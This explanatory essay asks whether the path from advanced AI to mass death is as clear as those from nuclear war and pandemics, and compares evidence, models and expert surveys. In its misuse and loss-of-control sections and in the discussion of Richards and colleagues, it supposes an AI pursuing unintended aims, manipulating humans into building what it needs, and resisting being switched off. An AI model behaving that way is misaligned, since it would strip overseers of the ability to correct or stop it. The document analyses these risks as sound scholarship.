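# Is the path from advanced AI to human deaths clear enough to treat AI like pandemics and nuclear weapons?

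## The 2023 statement on extinction and the demand for a mechanism

Some AI researchers think that advanced AI systems could one day cause human extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement signed by several hundred researchers and executives, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Critics soon objected that everyone knows how a virus or a nuclear warhead kills people, but the signatories had not explained how an AI system would do it. The argument continued, and it reached a far larger public in September 2026, when a resignation post by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic set off an online panic, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

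The statement drew much of its weight from the people who signed it. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there were more than 350 signatories on the day of release. Some of them study the dangers to which the statement compares AI, such as Alan Robock, a climate scientist who works on the aftermath of nuclear war.

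The signatories claimed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should rank with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They gave no probability, no date and no account of how it would happen. They kept the text short because, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, thought that a long list of remedies would dilute the message. Hendrycks told Heaven, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, that the Center chose the word "extinction" because it wanted something clearer than "existential risk", which can mean a lot of things to different people.

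Oddly, though, the statement applies "extinction" only to AI. Pandemics and nuclear war appear as "societal-scale risks", and one can put them high on the list without believing that either could kill everyone. At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, read the sentence mainly as a comparison. Two days later, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction at all. He had meant to put AI in the same bucket as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk worth taking seriously without panic.

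### The first objections

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera, wrote in a June 2023 letter, *Existential Risk?*, that he did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He said he would ask people who thought it could, out of respect for Hinton and Bengio. He described their answers at Halloween in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Some had told him that a malicious person might use AI to make a biological weapon. Others thought an AI system might wipe people out unintentionally, much as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these scenarios "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He added that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth will never lead hostile aliens here.

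Ng is right that people who assert a danger should give some account of how it would happen. But he doesn't address how much the answers he received differ in detail. The bioweapon scenario includes a person, a motive and a tool, and researchers can test whether AI helps anyone make such a weapon, while the comparison with extinct species gives an outcome and hardly any of the steps leading to it.

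Other critics raised slightly different objections. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had long urged caution about AI, told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was not very worried about extinction for the time being because the scenarios were not concrete. In *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, supported work on reducing any risk but wanted the statement to be more specific. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven that there was no more evidence for such risks than in 1950. Her objection is separate because a scenario can be specific without any evidence to support it.

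Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues went further in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* and asked what would have to happen for AI to cause human extinction. They considered superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting, and altering the environment. They thought each was blocked for now. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so an AI that killed everyone would first need a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories. To kill people directly on a large scale, it would need control over weapons of mass destruction. People also decide how many data centres to build. They call these obstacles checkpoints, where humans would notice the danger growing and could step in.

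This list is useful because it turns a general doubt into conditions that people can monitor. But a list drawn from past extinctions may miss a method without precedent, and a checkpoint protects people only if they recognise it and act. Richards and colleagues consider an AI that manipulates humans into building what it needs. Their remedy, teaching people to spot manipulation and building tools against it, seems inadequate against an AI they assume is cleverer than any human.

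Bengio, who supported the statement, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there were computer science arguments explaining how AI could turn against humans, but he broke off for lack of time, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. In a written reply to sceptics, he listed the skills that would make a very capable AI dangerous if it had harmful goals: strategic reasoning, persuasion, inventing new technologies, and hacking. Someone in Ng's position would still want to know what the AI would do with these skills.

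### What a causal pathway is

What the critics wanted is a causal pathway: the sequence of steps by which a hazard leads to deaths, each of which someone can check separately. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, take a formula from general risk analysis that helps to sort the steps:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard is the source of danger, including how severe and how common it is. Exposure is the extent to which people or property are in its way. Vulnerability is how easily it harms them once it reaches them. The equation is meant to be notional, and the multiplication sign shows only that the terms interact.

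A river flood is an example. Heavy rain raises the river, the water tops the bank and enters houses, and some of the people inside drown. If such a flood comes once in a hundred years (the hazard), 10,000 people live on the flood plain (the exposure), and one in a thousand of those in the water's path dies (the vulnerability), then the flood kills ten people when it comes, and the average is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1 deaths a year. If any of the three terms is zero, nobody dies. River gauges give the first number, a census the second, and records of past floods the third. A reservoir upstream reduces the hazard, a ban on building near the river reduces exposure, and sirens reduce vulnerability.

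Hendrycks and Mazeika add a further term, dividing the whole by the ability to cope, which for a flood would mean boats, hospitals and money to rebuild. They suggest that this ability may be zero after a loss of control over a powerful AI, which would make the risk limitless. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that people would be helpless, which critics doubt.

For extinction, the formula requires exposure to include every person on Earth, even those on remote islands and in submarines. Vulnerability must also be total, since a few thousand survivors might rebuild a population. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied this problem for AI in 2025.

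Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn, in discussing what to expect of safety research, that looking for a single root cause and a straight chain of events leaves out feedback loops, competitive pressure and a careless safety culture. That seems right, and it applies to floods too. A levee makes people feel safe, so more of them build behind it, and the next breach kills more people. But hydrologists can describe and measure that loop, so a pathway can branch or circle back and still consist of steps that people can check.

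### Four grades of clarity

How much people know about a pathway varies a great deal, and it helps to distinguish four grades. The examples all involve water.

1. People have observed the deaths. Rivers flood and drown people every year.
2. Science accounts for every step, but the whole has never occurred. An asteroid could land in the ocean and drown the cities on its shores. Astronomers can track asteroids and physicists can work out the energy of the impact, and people have drowned in large waves from other causes.
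3. Someone has written down a scenario, and some of its steps remain untested. Saboteurs might break into the control systems of a dozen dams and open all the gates on one wet night. Perhaps nobody has checked whether the gates respond to remote commands.
4. Someone argues for the outcome without giving steps. A sufficiently clever enemy, the argument might go, would find some way to drown the country.

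Grades 1 and 2 count as a demonstrated mechanism, meaning a causal pathway whose steps people have observed in the world or in experiments. Most of the 2023 critics were in effect saying that the case for extinction risk from AI was grade 4, or a weak grade 3.

The grades measure how well we know the pathway to harm, not how likely the harm is. The asteroid has a clear pathway but is very unlikely to arrive this century. A grade 4 danger may be quite likely, but nobody can estimate its probability step by step because the steps aren't known. Each grade also applies to a specific outcome of a hazard. River floods are grade 1 for drownings, but nobody knows of a pathway from them to human extinction.

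### Deaths, catastrophe and extinction

People often conflate the claims that AI could cause deaths, that it could cause a catastrophe, and that it could cause extinction. A catastrophe here is an event that kills millions of people or more without ending the species. A million deaths would be about one in every 8,000 people now alive, so evidence that AI could kill that many is only weak evidence that it could kill everyone.

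Surveys can blur the question further when their thresholds combine different kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as before. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. A financial crash could therefore qualify even if it killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have pictured different causal pathways to the threshold. The results show serious concern among the panel, but they cannot show how likely AI is to kill a million people, let alone cause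 extinction.

"Existential risk" is broader still. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using the term for extinction and for any irreversible decline in humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny might count even if everyone lived. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both supporters and critics switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether the terms mean the same thing.

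The disagreement is smaller once one separates the claim that AI could kill millions from the claim that it could cause extinction. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could play a part in millions of deaths, for instance if a military built a faulty system into its nuclear forces. They call extinction by a superintelligence unlikely and deny that it should be a global priority. Schneier rejects the extinction claim but still wants AI ranked with pandemics. His position is coherent, since governments prepare for pandemics that would kill millions without first requiring proof that one could kill everybody. A good case that AI could cause a catastrophe might justify much of what the statement was meant to achieve, even without the claim about extinction.

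### Misuse and loss of control

The pathway also depends on who or what wants the harm. In misuse, a person wants it and uses AI as a tool. Researchers study how much AI help raises that person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other sources of help such as a search engine or a textbook. This increase is usually called uplift.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. People usually raise it together with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. This pathway depends more on the AI itself, which needs an aim that leads to harm, the ability to carry it out, and some way to withstand people trying to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues note that the misuse and misalignment pathways rest on different assumptions about what AI can do, and that the misalignment pathway usually requires systems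 at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks.

The two pathways can overlap. Saeri and colleagues had one category for people who use AI as a weapon and another for dangerous abilities in the systems themselves, but conceded that an AI that helps to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Still, evidence for one pathway does not support the other. An experiment in which novices make a pathogen with a chatbot's help would not show whether an AI would ever resist being shut down.

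On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests that people are the greater danger. They held that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. This is a strong reason to study misuse first. The argument is weaker for extinction, because few people want everyone dead, including themselves, and a misaligned AI might not share their reluctance.

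### What equal treatment could mean

People who agree on the danger may still disagree about what treating AI like pandemics and nuclear weapons would mean. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks asked for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Schneier was thinking of the effort spent on future pandemics, which he called a really low bar. The possible measures range from research funding, through monitoring, licensing and treaties, to an outright ban, and they probably don't all need the same evidence.

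Funding research requires the least evidence of how AI could kill people. If the danger proves unreal, governments have lost some money and some scientists' time, and research can turn a vague argument into steps that people can test. Richards and colleagues want some of this work to continue, but they object to giving it priority because money and attention are limited. They point out that a large asteroid has struck before and another could threaten the species, yet governments spend relatively little on deflecting the next one because a strike is so improbable. Their example suggests that a clear mechanism is not enough to make a risk a priority, since its probability also matters.

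Monitoring requires some idea of what to look for. A health agency can test sewage for a virus because it knows how to identify the virus. An agency watching for dangerous AI would need a scenario with visible early steps, or at least a list, such as Bengio's, of worrying abilities.

Licensing immediately imposes costs on particular companies. In his Halloween letter, Ng opposed licences for large models because he thought they would impede open-source development and slow innovation. A regulator would have to show why one system needs a licence and another does not, and evidence about what the systems can do probably matters more for that than a theory of extinction. A treaty requires persuading rival governments, each of which has reason to suspect the others' motives and needs some way to check compliance.

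A ban would give up the technology's benefits along with its danger. Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut their data centres at once. The company heads did not, which suggests they thought the danger was further off. They may still have thought it was real, since someone running a company can fear a race and see little use in dropping out alone.

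Supporters of strong measures on weak evidence often reason from expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Richards and colleagues liken this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss outweighs every other consideration if its probability is above zero, which ends all discussion. But the argument about AI does not need an infinite loss. With eight billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which is enough to justify a good deal of expense. At grade 4, however, nobody can say why the probability should be one in 10,000 rather than one in ten or one in a billion.

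Lazar and colleagues have doubts, but they would still apply the precautionary principle to AI, which holds that lack of full proof of a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Under that rule, a government need not wait for grade 1. It still has to decide how much evidence it needs before acting, and a worldwide ban would require more than a research grant.

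## Nuclear war and pandemics: how much of the path to mass death is known

The paths from a warhead or a virus to millions of deaths are largely clear, but the paths to everyone's death become uncertain, each at a different point. Critics of the 2023 statement tend to assume that both paths to mass death are clear from start to finish.

### The atomic bomb before it existed

Governments took the atomic bomb seriously years before anyone built one. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum for the British authorities on a "super-bomb". Physicists had known for little more than a year that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that may split other nuclei. Earlier estimates suggested that a bomb would need tons of uranium. Frisch and Peierls calculated how much a bomb would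 need if someone could separate out uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily.

The quantity they wanted was the critical mass, the smallest lump in which the chain reaction keeps itself going. It depends on how far a neutron travels, on average, before it splits a nucleus:

λ = 1 / (n × σ)

Here n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the target area each nucleus presents to a neutron. Frisch and Peierls assumed a cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which made λ about 2.6 centimetres. In a ball much smaller than that, most neutrons would escape through the surface before they hit anything. They calculated a critical radius of about 0.8 λ, or 2.1 centimetres. A ball of uranium that size would weigh roughly 600 grams. They thought a five-kilogram bomb would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite, and that its radiation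 would go on killing people afterwards.

The estimate of the mass was badly wrong. The true cross-section is nearly ten times smaller, and a bare ball of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to become critical. But the conclusion still held, because an aircraft can carry 50 kilograms too. Other physicists could also find the error, since the argument depended on a number they could measure in a laboratory with small samples. A British committee arranged the measurements, and by July 1941 it had raised the estimate of the mass to about 11 kilograms and judged that a bomb was feasible.

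The atomic bomb as understood in 1940 falls between grades 2 and 3 on the four grades of clarity. Physicists could explain the explosion, but nobody had separated uranium-235 in quantity, and the method Frisch and Peierls proposed later failed, though engineers found others. The episode gives some support to people who want governments to act on a danger without precedent. But Frisch and Peierls had a short calculation that a sceptic could repeat, while Bengio's list of dangerous AI abilities includes nothing comparable to a critical mass.

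### Blast, heat and radiation

Hiroshima and Nagasaki moved the direct effects of the bomb to grade 1. Estimates of the dead in the two cities by the end of 1945 run from about 110,000 to about 210,000. The range is wide because the bombs destroyed records, but doctors had little doubt about the causes of death. Buildings fell on people, heat burned them, and others who had seemed unhurt died of radiation sickness within weeks. Since 1950 researchers have followed about 120,000 people, most of them survivors, and have related their cancer rates to their radiation doses.

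The nuclear powers then set off more than 500 weapons in the atmosphere. In Nevada, American engineers built and furnished houses to see what a blast would do to them. But people who understand a mechanism can still misjudge the size of its effects. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with two and a half times the predicted force, and its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

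Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied the aftermath of nuclear war since the 1980s, considers deaths from blast, burns and immediate radiation relatively easy to compute. In the announcement of his Stanford lecture, CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), he says that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would. Most of humanity would survive that, so the argument that nuclear war could cause extinction depends on its later effects on climate and food.

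Nuclear tests gave almost no information about how a city burns, because they took place over deserts, atolls and Arctic islands. Of the two bombed cities, Hiroshima, with its wooden houses, developed a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column that draws in air from all sides. Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven terrain, according to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020).

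### From burning cities to famine

In the feared sequence, burning cities produce soot, and the heat carries some of it upwards. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, spreading around the globe and blocking sunlight. The ground cools, crops fail, and people starve even in countries that were not bombed.

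Parts of this process have occurred naturally. After the Tambora volcano erupted in Indonesia in 1815, the haze cooled the northern hemisphere and ruined harvests in New England and Europe. Large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and lifted it higher, much as models of nuclear war predict. But the wildfires put no more than about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. For the smallest war that most modellers consider, they assume five million tonnes, 250 times as much.

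In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led an attempt to trace the sequence from nuclear war to the number of people without food. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reported that the worst case put five billion people on the brink of death. Her team ran six amounts of soot through a climate model, then fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries. The smaller amounts come from wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest from a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 15 kilotons. Four of the six cases show the range.

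| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest case, the calories harvested from the world's main crops fall by about 90% three to four years after the war. In the smallest, they fall by 7%, which is still a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961.

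The last column also depends on what the survivors do. Xia's team assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. Under those assumptions, a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could leave 2.5 billion people without food. If countries instead shared all food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the crops they now feed to animals, everyone could survive the same war. The models also leave out things that would make matters worse, such as fallout and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and things that would help, such as hardier crops and food from seaweed.

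### The dispute over soot

The 2022 study assumed an amount of soot instead of simulating the fires. Its figure of five million tonnes for a small war comes from earlier work, in which researchers multiplied the number of people in the target area by the fuel per person (houses, furniture and so on), then by the share that burns and the share that turns to soot. Using that amount, Mills, Toon and colleagues calculated in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014) that a war between India and Pakistan would bring the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years and destroy 20% to 50% of the ozone layer over populated areas.

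In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from the same war of 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter. The fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the earlier figure, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain removes it.

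They also skipped the fires and started their climate model with five million tonnes of soot at the height the earlier researchers had assumed, and got roughly the same cooling as those researchers. So the two groups largely agree on what soot in the upper atmosphere does to the climate, but disagree about whether a burning city would put it there.

A firestorm after a nuclear strike needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The Los Alamos team simulated a strike on a suburb of Atlanta because it had good data for the suburb and was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. Alan Robock, the climate scientist who later signed the statement on AI, and two colleagues objected that the area that would burn had less than 1.5 kilograms of fuel per square metre, far too little for a firestorm and less than a tenth of what any of the South Asian targets contains. They also objected that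 the simulation covered only 40 minutes of fires that would last for hours, and that it assumed dry air, which leaves out the heat that condensing water adds to a rising plume.

Hess recounts that the Los Alamos team replied with new simulations. At 720 kilograms of fuel per square metre, 72 times the amount in the original run, the fires made only about six times as much soot because they ran short of oxygen. The team added that it had, if anything, exaggerated the soot by assuming that all the carbon in the fuel turns into it, and that concrete cities collapse into rubble, which smothers flames. Its point about oxygen is good, but adding fuel to a model based on an American suburb does not make it represent Karachi or Delhi. Robock's objection that the model left out moisture also still holds. The team conceded the omission but argued that rain from the plume might wash out more soot than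 the extra heat would lift.

Lawrence Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, got an intermediate result. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) found that fires burning 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre had no effect on the world's average climate. At 160 kilograms, with 100 such fires at once, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the ground. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

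Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists mostly find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He suspects the laboratories of protecting a strategy of striking first, which would make little sense if the attacker's own harvests failed. Both sides do have interests at stake, as he admits, and that is a reason to check each group's assumptions carefully. But we can't use those interests to determine how much fuel a city contains, and the Livermore result doesn't fit his pattern very well.

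### The National Academies' assessment

The newest official assessment is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress ordered. The committee mapped a "causal pathway" from the choice of targets through fire, smoke, climate and ecosystems to society. It did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. It concluded that uncertainty grows along the pathway because each step adds its own.

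The National Academies committee concluded that the ability to simulate the climate is relatively robust, but that scientists understand much less well how a war would be fought, how cities would burn, how ecosystems would react and how societies would cope. Past city fires may be a poor guide because builders now use different materials. A blast wave can blow out flames or leave smouldering rubble that flares up later, and nobody has a good model of which will happen. The committee noted that policymakers most need answers about human behaviour, where the uncertainty is greatest.

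The committee also questioned the size of the wars in earlier studies. It judged that a country would probably use about half its arsenal and keep the rest in reserve, and the largest of its four scenarios has 2,000 warheads. The famine figure of five billion comes from Xia's largest case, which has 4,400 warheads, more than twice as many as the biggest war the committee thought plausible. Still, 2,000 warheads on cities might produce an enormous amount of soot. The weapons laboratories' studies don't cover wars this large because both looked only at 100 small bombs.

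A 2026 University of Exeter study, reported in the Spanish press by Piacente (2026) in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, modelled a nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia. It found that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C in the first year, with disruption for about six years. But it also started by assuming five million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, so it does not settle the central disagreement over whether the soot would get there. According to Ross, a United Nations panel is due to report on the whole subject in 2027.

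Nuclear famine probably belongs between grades 2 and 3. People have observed firestorms, smoke in the stratosphere, volcanic cooling and failed harvests separately and on a much smaller scale, but never as one sequence. The path to extinction by nuclear winter is less well known, at grade 3. Even Xia's worst case leaves about 1.4 billion of 6.7 billion people with food, and Australia and New Zealand fare much better than most countries. Toon thinks the deaths could approach the population of the planet, and points out that an asteroid 66 million years ago caused a similar but more extreme shock that killed off about 75% of known species. That shows a darkened sky can cause extinctions, but not that it would wipe out humans, who can store food and grow mushrooms without sunlight.

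### What pandemics have done

The pathway for pandemics is shorter. A germ spreads from person to person and kills some of those it infects. One can estimate the deaths by multiplying the population by the share who catch the disease and the share of infected people who die. If a virus infected 30% of eight billion people and killed 2.5% of those infected, it would kill 60 million.

Every step of this is grade 1. The influenza of 1918 killed between about 17 million and 100 million people, commonly estimated at 50 million, out of a world population of about 1.8 billion. In 2005 American scientists rebuilt the virus from genetic fragments in preserved tissue and found that it killed laboratory mice within days. Governments have reported about seven million deaths from COVID-19. The World Health Organization compared total deaths with those expected in normal years and estimated that the pandemic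 had caused 14.9 million deaths by the end of 2021. Doctors identified the virus within weeks and could track its spread by testing people.

Experts also warned of a pandemic a few months before COVID-19 appeared. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, described a very real threat that a respiratory germ would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Arvind Narayanan, who with Lazar had disputed the urgency of the 2023 statement, discusses the warning with Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They note that at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and that governments never carried out most of them.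 In their view, voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation.

If a clear mechanism were enough to make governments act, they would have prepared for pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the world neglects well-founded dangers and should address those first. But the failure to prepare for pandemics also suggests that governments could ignore a risk from AI even after someone had traced every step of it, so waiting for a demonstrated mechanism may not lead them to act.

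### Where the record ends

No disease in the historical record has come close to ending the human species. In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within a few years, and the population recovered. To cause extinction, a disease would have to infect everyone and kill everyone it infected. These two requirements tend to work against each other, because a germ that kills its hosts quickly gives them less time to infect others. Some people also resist almost any infection, and others live in remote places or cut themselves off.

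Disease has probably wiped out other species, though. The native rats of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, died out soon after a ship brought black rats there in 1899, and DNA from museum specimens suggests that a parasite carried by the black rats killed them. But the native rats lived only on that island and had never been exposed to the parasite. It would be much harder for one germ to reach more than eight billion people spread over every continent.

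Some people worry more about a germ designed to get around these limits. Nobody has shown that an engineered germ has caused a pandemic. The nearest case may be an influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 after 20 years' absence, almost identical to strains from around 1950. Many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory freezer or a vaccine trial. Some scientists and intelligence agencies think COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, but others dispute this. Neither case would show whether anyone could make a germ much deadlier than the worst natural ones. An engineered pandemic that kills millions is therefore at best between grades 2 and 3, and one that kills everyone is a scenario with several untested steps.

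### How RAND rated the three risks

RAND put nuclear war, pandemics and AI in one table in 2024, along with asteroids, climate change and supervolcanoes. Congress had passed a law in 2022 that required an assessment of risks to human civilisation, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, wrote it. (This Narayanan is Anu Narayanan of RAND.) Their ratings for the three risks in the 2023 statement were roughly these:

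| | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst consequences | Hundreds of millions die directly and billions indirectly; ecological damage could cause extinction | Widespread death and illness, with huge economic and social disruption | Worse nuclear, pandemic and climate risks; unstable societies and infrastructure; possibly human disempowerment |
| Likelihood | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Human behaviour raises it, while science improves the ability to cope | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions and much else |
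| Quality of evidence | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less predictable, but better studied than those of many other global risks | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered germs | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

The critics can fairly cite the bottom row. AI has the weakest evidence of the three, and even the modelling is missing. Scientists dispute the theory of nuclear winter, but they can run each other's inputs through their own models to find the step where they disagree. In 2024, AI researchers had little that would let them do the same.

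But the row also separates natural pandemics from engineered ones. The evidence for natural pandemics is strong, while Willis and colleagues found little for engineered ones and said nearly the same about AI. Natural pandemics are widely accepted as a danger but have never threatened the species, and people who worry that a pandemic could kill everyone usually have an engineered one in mind. The pandemic risk most relevant to extinction is therefore about as poorly supported as the claim about AI.

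Scientists know in detail what a nuclear warhead does to a city, but published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from almost zero to more than 80%. The estimates vary this widely because whether a war happens depends on what a few leaders decide.

In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts for the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI highest among 17 threats to health (Benton, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*). The commission's AI category includes the development and use of biological weapons, so AI may rank high partly because of the pathway it shares with pandemics. This ranking is weak evidence about the risk from AI systems that act on their own.

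Nuclear weapons and pandemics have both caused deaths on the scale of a catastrophe or close to it. Two small atomic bombs killed about 200,000 people at most, and anyone can multiply their effects by the number of warheads to estimate the toll of a larger attack. Influenza has killed tens of millions. Predictions of famine after a nuclear war come from models, as does nearly everything known about an engineered pandemic. Nobody has observed any part of the path from billions of deaths to extinction.

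The difference in evidence affects how governments can prepare, because they can try to prevent a disaster that nobody can describe but can't know what supplies to stockpile for it. Willis and colleagues also listed what governments could do about each risk. For nuclear war they could stockpile food and medicine, and for pandemics they could develop vaccines and treatments faster. For AI, the paper suggested ways to prevent a disaster, including human oversight of high-risk decisions and a pause in development until safety rules exist. It said the response and recovery category did not apply to AI because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

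## Igniting the atmosphere and the particle collider: ruling out a threat that had never occurred

Studies of nuclear war and pandemics can start from past deaths, but physicists have twice had to judge a threat that had never killed anyone. During the Second World War, some wondered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In 2008, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had to answer critics who feared that a new collider would destroy the Earth. Both groups correctly concluded that these disasters would not happen.

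### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The worry goes back at least to 1942, three years before anyone tested a bomb. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might be hot enough to make hydrogen nuclei in the air and the oceans fuse into helium. The energy released would heat the surrounding gas and make it fuse too, until the reaction had consumed the whole atmosphere. Later calculations focused on nitrogen, which makes up almost four-fifths of the air.

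Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical work at Los Alamos, dismissed the idea at once. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, took it more seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him calling it "the ultimate catastrophe", and he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take the chance. Teller gave the problem to a colleague, Emil Konopinski. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* recounts a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

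By the first test, in July 1945, the question had become a joke. Enrico Fermi reportedly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. But the flash lasted so much longer than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

The best-known written version of the argument is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is from August 1946, a year after the war ended, though some popular accounts, including Hackaday's, date it to six months before the test. The report may therefore be more careful than the calculations the physicists had when they set off the bomb.

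### The calculation in LA-602

A fire spreads if the burning material heats its surroundings faster than it loses heat. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same test to a mass of very hot air. The gain comes from nitrogen nuclei, which release energy when they collide and fuse. The loss comes from electrons. They pick up some of this energy, and when a fast electron swerves past a nucleus it gives off radiation, much as in an X-ray tube. Air is transparent to that radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of gas. The authors compared the two rates:

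safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

If the safety factor is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every collision led to a reaction, which made the cross-section about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly the full size of the nuclei. In one version of the calculation, they also ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart. They took the energy from each reaction to be 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a high figure. They also considered steam from a heated ocean, which would add hydrogen to the air, but judged that hydrogen's reactions could not add much to those already assumed for nitrogen.

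Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and just above 10 MeV the safety factor fell to about 1.6, which the authors found disquieting. A temperature of 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

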